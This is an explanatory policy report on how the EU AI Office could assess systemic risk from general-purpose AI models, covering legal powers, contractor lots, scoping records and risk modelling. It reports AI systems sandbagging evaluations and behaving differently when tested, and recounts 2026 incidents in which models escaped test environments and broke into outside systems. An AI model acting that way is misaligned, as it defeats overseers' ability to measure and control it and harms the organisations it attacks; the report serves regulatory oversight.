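# A standard process and reporting template for assessing systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

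## What the process and the template are for

A standard process for assessing systemic risk is a fixed sequence of steps that a regulator follows each time it judges whether a powerful AI model endangers the public. The reporting template is a form with fixed fields where the assessors record their evidence, reasoning and conclusion. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind such models. It has hired outside contractors to write both documents, and it calls the process a "reference procedure".

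Without a standard process and template, two companies can report on the same danger in ways that can't be compared. Suppose companies A and B each test whether their model can help with hacking (the figures are invented). Company A gives its model 40 short puzzles, with one attempt at each and no tools, and reports that the model solved 62%. Company B tests its model on 12 simulated office networks, with a command line, ten attempts and plenty of computing power, and reports a complete break-in on three of them. A calls its result "moderate capability", while B writes that its model stays "below the critical level". Even if neither company has hidden anything, an official who reads both reports cannot tell which model is riskier, because A's model might have done far better with tools and B's might solve every one of A's puzzles.

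The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't fix the tasks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* faults the Code for not specifying how to test. Companies have their own safety practices, but they adopted them voluntarily and describe them in their own words. To compare those practices with a draft of the Code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had to go through the draft's safety measures and match each company's commitments to them. A regulator that receives new reports with every new model cannot do this matching by hand each time.

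Requiring every company to run an identical test would settle the comparison between A and B, but companies that know the tasks can train on them, deliberately or by accident. All models may score 100% next year on a test that separates them this year. Staff of the AI Office and of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also co-wrote an article in *Science* about the money and time that testing takes. The European Commission's announcement of the article, *New paper in Science* (2026), acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward".

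So it is better to standardize the steps and the fields. Two assessments can use different tasks and still be comparable if both state which harm they concern, the test conditions, how hard the testers tried, and how they got from a score to a conclusion. The comparison will be imperfect, but the official can at least see where the assessments differ. The regulator can also run the same tests on both models without showing the tasks to either company, which no single company could do.

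### The terms

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can draft letters, write software and, as part of another company's product, answer a bank's customers. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market, so the bank in this example is not the provider.

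Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the EU's AI Act than in ordinary speech. It means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the Union market or the public, and can spread at scale. A model that a few criminals could use to break into hundreds of hospitals in a month would pose a systemic risk, while a chatbot that gives one household bad tax advice does harm that isn't systemic.

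A risk scenario describes how a model's use or behaviour leads to a specified harm. In a scenario for that second case, a group with no expert staff uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used system for patient records, writes a working attack, enters hospital networks in several member states, and encrypts the files until the hospitals pay. A risk model breaks such scenarios into steps whose likelihood and harm assessors can estimate. Here the steps are finding the flaw, writing the attack, getting in, spreading and extorting. Separating them matters because an AI model rarely helps equally with every step. If finding the flaw is the step that holds such groups back, and the AI model is good only at writing the attack, it adds much less to the danger than its attack-writing score suggests.

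Tests supply evidence about some of those steps. A public test is an evaluation whose tasks or method anyone can inspect and run, such as a downloadable set of hacking puzzles with its scoring code. A private test is one whose tasks the regulator or its contractor withholds from providers and the public, such as a simulated hospital network that the AI Office has shown to no one. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, for example by training it to refuse requests for working attacks, filtering what users send to it, or giving access only to customers whose identity the provider has checked.

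### Capability, risk and compliance

An assessment can produce three sorts of statement, and much of a fixed template's value comes from keeping them separate. In a hypothetical example, a provider offers Model M through a paid online service, and the AI Office assesses it for cyber offence.

The illustrative statement "Model M broke into 6 of 20 simulated company networks" describes a capability of one version of the model under one set of conditions. It doesn't cover who will use the model or for what purpose.

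To estimate the risk from this result, an assessor needs facts that no test of the model can supply: how many people want to carry out such an attack, what they could already do without Model M, how well the targets defend themselves, and whether the safeguards hold against a determined attacker. With the same 6 out of 20, the risk can be small if only vetted security firms have access, or large if anyone can download the model and remove its refusals.

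A compliance finding is about whether a provider did what the law requires. A provider can break the law with a harmless model by never evaluating it, and can meet all its duties with a model that still carries some risk. People still tend to confuse compliance with safety. Taking a high score as proof of wrongdoing damages a careful provider's reputation because it tested thoroughly, while taking a complete file as proof of safety leaves the public exposed. In its tender notice, the Commission lists assessing compliance and investigating systemic risks as separate purposes of its own model evaluations.

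### The legal frame

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 51 defines which models fall under the stricter rules. A model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps).

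Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks that stem from them, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission gives the same list in its guidance to providers. Article 55 does not require providers to reduce risk to zero, which is one reason a regulator needs a stated way of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

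Article 56 provides for codes of practice. The current Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed this would be about five to fifteen companies. Signing is voluntary, but the duties under Article 55 are mandatory, so a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it meets them. Signatories submit a Safety and Security Model Report on each model to the AI Office.

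The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, above all where a model lowers the barriers for people who could not otherwise cause them.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- Cyber offence: large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
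- Harmful manipulation: the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at those who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model may pose, but these four have a fixed place in every assessment.

An amending regulation of July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a different category from general-purpose models, and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties of general-purpose providers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and one set covered model safety, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models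 already on the market. Assessment is therefore already part of the AI Office's work, while the contractors are still developing the standard process for it.

### What the Commission has ordered

The European Commission's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), divides the work into six lots. The Future of Life Institute, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, put the total at €9,080,000. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported that bids were due on 25 August 2025 and that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme. The Commission does not promise an equal split in the notice, but one would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years, which is not much for tests that have to keep up with the most advanced models.

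Five lots each cover one kind of risk and have similar tasks, which build on one another. The contractors hold risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds (levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that trigger a stated response). The scenarios show what is worth measuring. The contractors then develop new evaluation tools "that are private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework. They also produce a "reference procedure and reporting template" for assessing risk using those evaluations, which is the task most relevant to this report. Other tasks include regular briefings on new developments and complex studies on demand, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as an adversary would. Lot 6 covers all these kinds of risk and supplies software, cloud support and methods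 for "agentic" tests, in which a model acts over many steps with tools instead of answering one question.

Some contractors have announced their selection. FAR.AI (2026) names its partners on Lot 1 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, and SecureBio (2026) confirms them. Neither ITPro's report on Capgemini's consortium nor Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) gives a lot number, but the consortia's subjects match Lots 2 and 5.

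| Lot | Subject | Contractors named in these announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais |
| 3 | Loss of control | none |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red-teaming; no lead named |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
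| 6 | Interface for agentic evaluations | none |

In Lot 1, for example, SecureBio will bring established evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write custom ones for biological scenarios that no existing test covers. It will also test human experts on the same material so that models' scores can be compared with theirs.

Unlike the other four subjects, the "sociotechnical risks" in Lot 5 are not among the Code's four risks. Werner describes them as societal disruption or the erosion of democratic processes. For the other subjects, the AI Office can compare its own assessment with one that every signatory must make anyway, but for sociotechnical risks there may be no signatory assessment to compare.

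Dividing the work into lots could also lead five teams to deliver five different procedures and templates. As the notice is worded, the procedure and the template are tasks within each of the five risk lots, and FAR.AI accordingly refers to standardised reporting procedures "for CBRN risks". Officials would then be unable to compare a cyber assessment with a biological one, even for the same model. A common core of steps and fields, with a technical annex for each risk, would address this, but someone at the AI Office would have to insist on it early.

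A redacted version of the AI Office's own finished assessment could serve as a minimum standard, setting the least that a provider's risk analysis must contain and show. With the sensitive content removed, the assessment would still be a worked example of the analysis the Office expects from providers. This is a design idea, and the Commission's notice does not mention a redacted version.

The template does not seem to be public yet, which is unsurprising because Technopolis Group expects its project to run to the end of 2028. Two other Commission forms could be confused with it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the first, published on 4 November 2025, which providers fill in after a serious incident. Its fields follow the information that signatories must report under the Code, and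 the risk-assessment template may well take the same approach. The second form, in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, is for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, not for providers of general-purpose models.

### Who reads a report

The AI Office's technical staff must be able to repeat the assessment, so they need the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. A colleague who joins a year later should be able to run the same tests on Model M's successor and compare the results.

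Enforcement lawyers have to defend the assessment, possibly in court. They should expect a well-funded opponent, because inadequate safety precautions can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Swiss news site cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The lawyers must be able to trace each conclusion to dated evidence and each alleged failing to a particular duty, and to see which parts of the assessment rest on expert judgement and which on measurement.

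Political decision-makers have little time and the widest choice of responses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, told reporters that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should of course not put it on the market. Whether that is right depends on what "very dangerous" refers to. If the company means what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, restricted access may be enough. If it means the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are counted, she is surely right. She can learn from the first page of a good report which of the two is meant, how sure the assessors are, and what each available response would change.

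Providers read an assessment report to find out what they must fix and whether they can contest it. A provider consists of many people, and the Code requires it to allocate four kinds of responsibility, which *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A finding that names the scenario and the safeguard that failed can go directly to the person who owns that risk, while a general expression of concern will probably be passed from person to person.

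The public, including researchers, journalists and firms that build on the model, should be able to check that an assessment took place, which risks it covered, what it concluded and on what kind of evidence. They should not be able to learn from the report how to attack a hospital or what the private tests contain. The technical staff need that sensitive detail, so no single text can serve both groups. The regulator therefore keeps the full version and removes the sensitive content to produce a redacted one for the public.

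### The steps of the process

The tender notice covers the risk model, the thresholds, the tests, the procedure and the template. The other steps below add what a regulator needs before and after those five items. Steps 8 and 9 are part of the design idea of a redacted minimum standard.

1. Decide which model, which version and which risks to assess, and who does the work.
2. Build the risk model from risk scenarios, and set thresholds before anyone has seen a result.
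3. Choose public and private tests that measure the steps in the risk model where the AI model could make a difference.
4. Run the tests under recorded conditions, with enough elicitation (effort to bring out the model's full ability) that a low score means something.
5. Turn the results into an estimate of the risk, first without safeguards and then with them.
6. Compare the estimate with the thresholds and decide on a response, recording any compliance finding separately.
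7. Complete the reporting template, which gives the full version of the report.
8. Remove the sensitive content to produce the redacted version.
9. Use the redacted version as the minimum standard against which to check providers' own risk analyses.
10. Update the assessment when the model, its safeguards or the threat changes, and check from time to time whether the process itself works.

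## Deciding what to assess and who does the work

Assessors first set the scope. Before anyone runs a test, they write down what prompted the assessment, which version of the model they will examine, what access they need, how much effort the case deserves and who will do the work. They do this first so that no one can choose the scope to suit the results.

### What starts an assessment

Most assessments will probably begin with a new model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office should therefore hear of a model before customers do. Nobody has evidence of a particular danger at that stage, so a light assessment of all four of the Code's risks is enough to begin with.

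An alert from the scientific panel is more specific. The panel's 60 independent experts support the AI Office's enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the AI Act, they can send a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The assessors can then examine that risk in depth from the start.

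Incidents also prompt assessments. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about break-ins by their models before the break-ins became public. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express. An incident proves that something can happen, which a test score rarely does, but assessors have to reconstruct the conditions afterwards, often from the provider's own logs. They should ask the provider on the first day to preserve those logs.

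The AI Office may also doubt a provider's report. For example, if the Model Report for Model M gives a low score for hacking but leaves out whether the model had any tools, that gap is reason enough to look. Outsiders can raise doubts too, through the Commission's complaints tool, its whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint from such a firm can be the factual basis for an inquiry. But the firm often depends on the provider it complains about. Uuk (2026) warns in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that the firm risks worse access, higher prices or the end of its service. The scoping record should therefore name the channel a complaint came through but not the complainant.

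### What exactly to assess

A model's name covers several different things, which can give very different results. The figures below are illustrative and use the 20 simulated company networks from the earlier example.

| What the testers run | Networks broken into, out of 20 (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Model M's public service, safeguards on, no tools | 0 |
| Public service, safeguards on, with a command line | 2 |
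| The same model and command line, safeguards off | 6 |
| Trusted-access version for vetted security firms, with their scanning software | 8 |
| Newer version that only the provider's staff use | 11 |

An assessor who tested only the first configuration would report that Model M can't break into anything. But it can when it has a command line, which most serious users would add. Assessors should therefore test the model with the tools a capable attacker would attach, even if the provider sells it without them. They also need to record the exact version, because providers update models without changing the name.

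Testers need to run the model with safeguards off to learn the most it can do, and with safeguards on to learn what an ordinary user can get out of it. Uuk argues that both tests are necessary because testing only the deployed version may hide abilities that matter for systemic risk. In the example, the safeguards prevent four of six break-ins, but this protection disappears if someone steals the model or finds a reliable way around its refusals.

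A trusted-access version is a model with fewer restrictions that the provider gives to selected customers, for instance so that security firms can look for flaws in their clients' systems. Leaving it out of the assessment would miss the stronger tool, but treating it as if anyone could use it would exaggerate the danger. The risk depends on how well the provider checks its customers and how easily a criminal could take over one of their accounts.

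Internal use is easy to forget because no customer is involved, but the incidents that alarmed the Commission in summer 2026 happened during testing. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations. A scope limited to products on sale would have missed the conditions in which both incidents arose.

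If the provider released Model M with open weights, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model, the result without safeguards (6 out of 20) would apply to the whole public. The provider couldn't fix this later, because an update doesn't reach copies people already have.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Office starts by talking to the provider. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and uses formal powers only when they aren't enough. A dialogue can supply much of the information for a scoping record, and a provider that answers fully may never receive a formal demand.

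According to Mondaq, a request for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office therefore has to know what it is looking for before it writes the request, which is a good reason to draft the scope first.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules on access are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

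To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that lists the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. Access can cover the programming interface that customers use, source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can include everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, to keep them private from the provider.

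Uuk had asked for an explicit right to test versions both with and without safeguards. The final article on access doesn't mention safeguards. The employee-level clause probably covers an unrestricted version if the provider's staff can use it, but a careful official would name that version in the decision to avoid a dispute.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider come into compliance, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so whether the request is justified depends on the quality of the assessment. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

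In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It needs both a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. Because a test result that shows serious risk is not enough by itself, the assessors have to collect evidence on compliance from the start if officials may need to act fast. Uuk criticised the draft for limiting interim measures to the period before proceedings, and the final text keeps that limit.

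Fines come last. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Statements from the Commission support the earlier date. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak (2026), writing for the news service MLex, quoted a Commission spokesman saying the same that day. These statements rule out Saturday 29 August and fit Monday 24 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

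On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq apply that number to the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her breakdown is probably more reliable, because it adds up to roughly the Commission's total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

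In the safety requests, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It enclosed guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. The companies' answers affect the scope of the AI Office's own assessment. For example, if a provider gave its outside testers only two weeks and no access to a version without safeguards, the AI Office can't rely on their results and has to plan more tests.

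The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. The word "simple" seems to mark this as the first step in an escalating process. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't reply, and that the company then risks a fine for not responding. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so the public can't infer from the absence of a letter whether a model is safe.

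### How deep to go

Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law that requires a regulator to match its actions to its aims. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the article in *Science* by Commission staff, presents this as an opportunity for scientific methods that build proportionality into evaluation practice. The Act doesn't define levels of assessment depth. The three levels below are a proposal, and the amounts of work are illustrative.

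| Level | What the assessors do | Access | Work per model and risk (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening pass | Read the provider's report and run quick public tests | The same as a paying customer | Half a person-month |
| Standard assessment | Build the full risk model and run public and private tests, with safeguards on and off | A special version for the evaluation | 4 person-months |
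| Full investigation | Add long tests, further training of the model, and study of its internals and logs | Up to that of the provider's staff | 18 person-months |

The AI Office doesn't have enough staff to investigate every risk from every model fully. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people can do 480 person-months of work a year. Suppose ten providers each release two models a year, and each model needs an assessment for each of the Code's four risks. Fully investigating all 80 cases would take 1,440 person-months, three times what the staff can supply. If all 80 are screened, 20 go on to a standard assessment and 5 of those to a full investigation, the three stages take 40, 80 and 90 person-months, or 210 in total. The remaining 270 have to cover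 the safety staff's other work.

An assessment should go to the next level if the evidence so far can't rule out that the model reaches a threshold for the risk. At the screening stage, the assessors should assume that a skilled and patient attacker would get much better results from the model than their quick test did. If Model M, with tools attached, fails at the first step in all 20 networks, they can stop there, but not if it breaks into two of them. Some harmless models will get a closer look under this rule, which takes a few months of work, but a dangerous model that passes screening may not be assessed again until something goes wrong.

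Assessors should skip the screening pass after a serious incident or an alert from the scientific panel, because there is already specific evidence to examine. If a provider refuses access, its assessment should also move up a level, so that providers don't benefit from refusing. If the AI Office lacks the staff for the next level, the assessors should record the question as open, because it would be false to report a low risk when nobody had time to look.

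Screening is weakest for loss of control, because a model could pass a quick test by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. Uuk cites the evaluation organisation METR, which wrote that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The most capable models should therefore start with a standard assessment for this risk.

### Who does the work

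The AI Office's own staff should write the assessment's conclusion because they answer to the public for it. They can also read confidential files from many providers and remember the last assessment. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, but it still has too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

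Contractors bring specialist skills and private tests that the AI Office would need years to develop. But the field is small and they have other clients, so an organisation that tests for the Commission this year may want work from a provider next year. Contractors can reasonably run tests and interpret results in their specialty, as long as the Office's staff can check the raw data and decide what follows.

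The Commission can also appoint independent experts for evaluations under Article 92, through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk found the draft rules weaker than those at other EU agencies. For example, the European Medicines Agency considers an expert's jobs in industry over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over five years. The final regulation adds a declaration of interest, which Uuk had requested, and lets the Commission end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. Uuk also proposed banning experts from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards, but the regulation's rules on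 experts don't include this.

The external evaluators that providers hire under the Code of Practice are separate from all of these. The AI Office wants to score them on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. On 21 October, it reported on the discussion in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. To count as qualified, evaluators need knowledge of the risk in question, such as virology or network security, and skill in testing models. They must also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence to count as independent. Participants were broadly positive but asked the AI Office to clarify several points, including how it would score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views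 may still change.

The two scores should stay separate. If the AI Office averaged them, a brilliant team that earned most of its income from one provider could get the same score as a competent team that earned nothing from it, and the official would no longer see why the first team's findings need checking. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the workshop didn't cover the scientific panel or the Commission's own independent experts. The Commission could voluntarily apply similar scores to its own experts, and it would be awkward to demand more of a provider's evaluators than of those experts.

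### Embedded evaluation

Most external evaluators test models through the same kind of interface that customers use. In embedded evaluation, they work inside the provider. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for an online workshop in January 2027, describes independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

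The case for placing evaluators inside the company is strongest where the danger arises before release. They could examine models that only staff use and read incident records, and might learn in advance about a new training method. None of this is visible through a customer's interface. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and evaluators inside the company would have time for the long and varied observation needed to notice the difference. If such evaluators had been in place in the summer of 2026, they might have questioned the test environments before the models got out, though this is speculation.

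Evaluators may gradually come to share the interests of the company they are supposed to judge, a problem known as capture. They depend on its staff for access and explanations, and may hope for a job there. This can soften a report even if nobody acts in bad faith. The AI Office lists cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible remedies, but both have drawbacks. An evaluator who leaves after six months takes away much of what they have learned about the provider's systems. Strict limits on past employment would exclude many of the people who understand those systems best. Despite his concern for independence, Uuk proposes waiving such limits until August 2028 because qualified people are scarce.

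Embedded evaluation looks most useful for loss of control and for risks from internal use. It adds less for cyber offence, because testers can run a simulated attack from outside if the provider gives them a version of the model without safeguards. In both cases, the evaluators should supply evidence, and officials who have never worked alongside the provider's staff should draw the conclusion. The call also raises questions about what evaluators may publish, which belong in the discussion of the redacted version.

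### Voluntary access in the United States and the United Kingdom

American and British government testers have worked with providers by agreement. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft also plans to develop shared datasets and testing methods with the American centre, and to join the British institute in studying how well safeguards work.

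Voluntary testing agreements can start early and run smoothly because the provider wants the tests and its engineers help set them up. But when the provider's interests diverge from the institute's, the provider can offer a shorter test period or withhold a version of the model, and an institute that relies on consent has little leverage. The Commission can compel access, but only through a formal decision, and a provider that resents being compelled may do no more than the decision requires.

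Cooperation is possible in the EU as well. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model before access became mandatory. The AI Office should usually ask for access first and keep a draft decision ready. The scoping record should then state who set the access conditions, because a low score means less if the provider chose the time limit.

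### A scoping record for Model M

This record fits on about a page. All of its entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Provider's notification of a new model. The provider's report gives a low hacking score without stating whether the model had tools. |
| Risk | Cyber offence. Separate records cover the other three risks. |
| Question | Could a group with no expert staff use Model M to attack hospitals in several member states? |
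| Version | Model M, version 1.3, with a digital fingerprint of the model file. Any update during testing requires a new entry. |
| Configurations to test | Public service with safeguards on; the same version with safeguards off; trusted-access version for security firms; newer version in use by the provider's staff. Command line and common hacking tools in every case. |
| Left out, and why | Open weights, because the provider hasn't published them. The safeguards-off test shows what a thief would obtain. |
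| Depth | Standard assessment. In the screening pass, Model M broke into 2 of 20 networks with safeguards on. |
| Rule for moving up | Full investigation if the tests can't rule out that the model reaches a threshold, or if the provider refuses a configuration. |
| Access | Programming interface at a speed that allows 5,000 test runs a day; logging of the tests switched off; no request for weights at this level. |
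| Legal route | Voluntary request first. Draft decision under Article 92 ready if the provider hasn't granted access within ten working days. |
| People | Three AI Office staff lead and write the conclusion. A contractor runs the private tests. One independent expert reviews the results. |
| Interests declared | The contractor tested another model for this provider 20 months ago. AI Office staff will therefore rescore a sample of its results. |
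| Time | Eight weeks from the first day of working access. |
| Known gaps | No information yet on how the provider checks trusted-access customers. Request under Article 91 in preparation. |
| Approval | A head of unit who isn't on the team signs before testing starts and approves any later change to the scope. |

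## Building the risk model and setting thresholds

One question in Model M's scoping record is whether a group with no expert staff could use the model to attack hospitals in several member states. Assessors can't answer this with a single test, because nobody will let such a group attack real hospitals. They have to split the question into parts that they can answer with a test, a statistic or an expert's judgement, and they can do most of this in a workshop. The AI Office's staff and contractors need to invite people with practical experience of the threat, such as a hospital's head of IT security and a police investigator who has worked on extortion cases.

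### From a danger to a scenario

Cyber offence covers far more kinds of attack than anyone can model. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but lets them decide how many to write and in how much detail.

SaferAI, one of the contractors on the Commission's CBRN lot, has published a way to narrow the choice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). It classifies actors on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, from hobby hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The categories in its example allow 560 combinations. The method drops implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets,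 and favours attacks that are already common and in which AI could help. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ends up with nine scenarios, including phishing by hobbyists, espionage by states, and ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

Data are easier to find for common attacks, but a list limited to them can miss new ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and mention AI agents as a possible new kind of attacker. In December 2025 they expected novel scenarios to make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. One incident doesn't prove them wrong about the size of the risk, but a workshop should include at least one unprecedented attack on its list.

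For Model M, the workshop participants choose the hospital scenario from earlier, in which a group with no expert staff carries out a ransomware attack through a flaw in a widely used patient-record system. They measure harm as the attack's cost to the hospital in euros. This measure is incomplete because attacks on critical infrastructure can also kill, as the SaferAI team notes, although it too counts only money for simplicity. In a hospital case, the assessors should record delayed operations and deaths on a separate line.

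### Splitting the path into steps

Three steps are enough for the calculation, instead of the five named earlier. Writing the code and breaking in count as one step, because it is often unclear whether a break-in failed because of the code or the hospital's defences. Extortion doesn't need a separate step, because the hospital bears most of the cost whether or not it pays.

Murray and colleagues discuss how finely to split an attack into steps. Experts find narrow steps easier to estimate, and assessors can match them to particular tests. But if the steps are very narrow, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying them out, and the combined estimates may then not match any attack that could happen. The team keeps splitting the attack until an expert can estimate each step, and leaves out any step that an attacker could skip.

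Workshop participants then record the baseline (the situation without AI), where Model M could make a difference, and the evidence for each figure. All figures here are illustrative. An attempt means one group's campaign against one hospital.

| Part of the path | Baseline without AI | How Model M could change it | Evidence for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 (40 groups, 5 attempts each) | More groups try, and each works faster | Police records, hospitals' incident reports |
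| Finding a usable flaw | 0.5 | It searches the software for the group | Published flaws, prices on criminal markets |
| Getting in, once the group has a flaw | 0.2 | It writes and corrects the attack code | Security firms' records of blocked and successful break-ins |
| Spreading and encrypting, once inside | 0.5 | It guides the group through an unfamiliar network | Case studies of past attacks |
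| Harm per success | €4 million | It helps the group pick the most damaging files | Recovery costs and lost income |

The evidence is weaker than the neat table suggests. When Murray and colleagues looked for baseline data on cyber-attacks, they found that criminals publish little about their operations, and mostly about the successful ones. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputation. Two sources may also give very different values for the same statistic. The record should therefore give the date and source of each figure and mark which ones are guesses.

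### The formula

The basic calculation multiplies the parts together:

Expected yearly harm = attempts a year × probability of each step × harm per success

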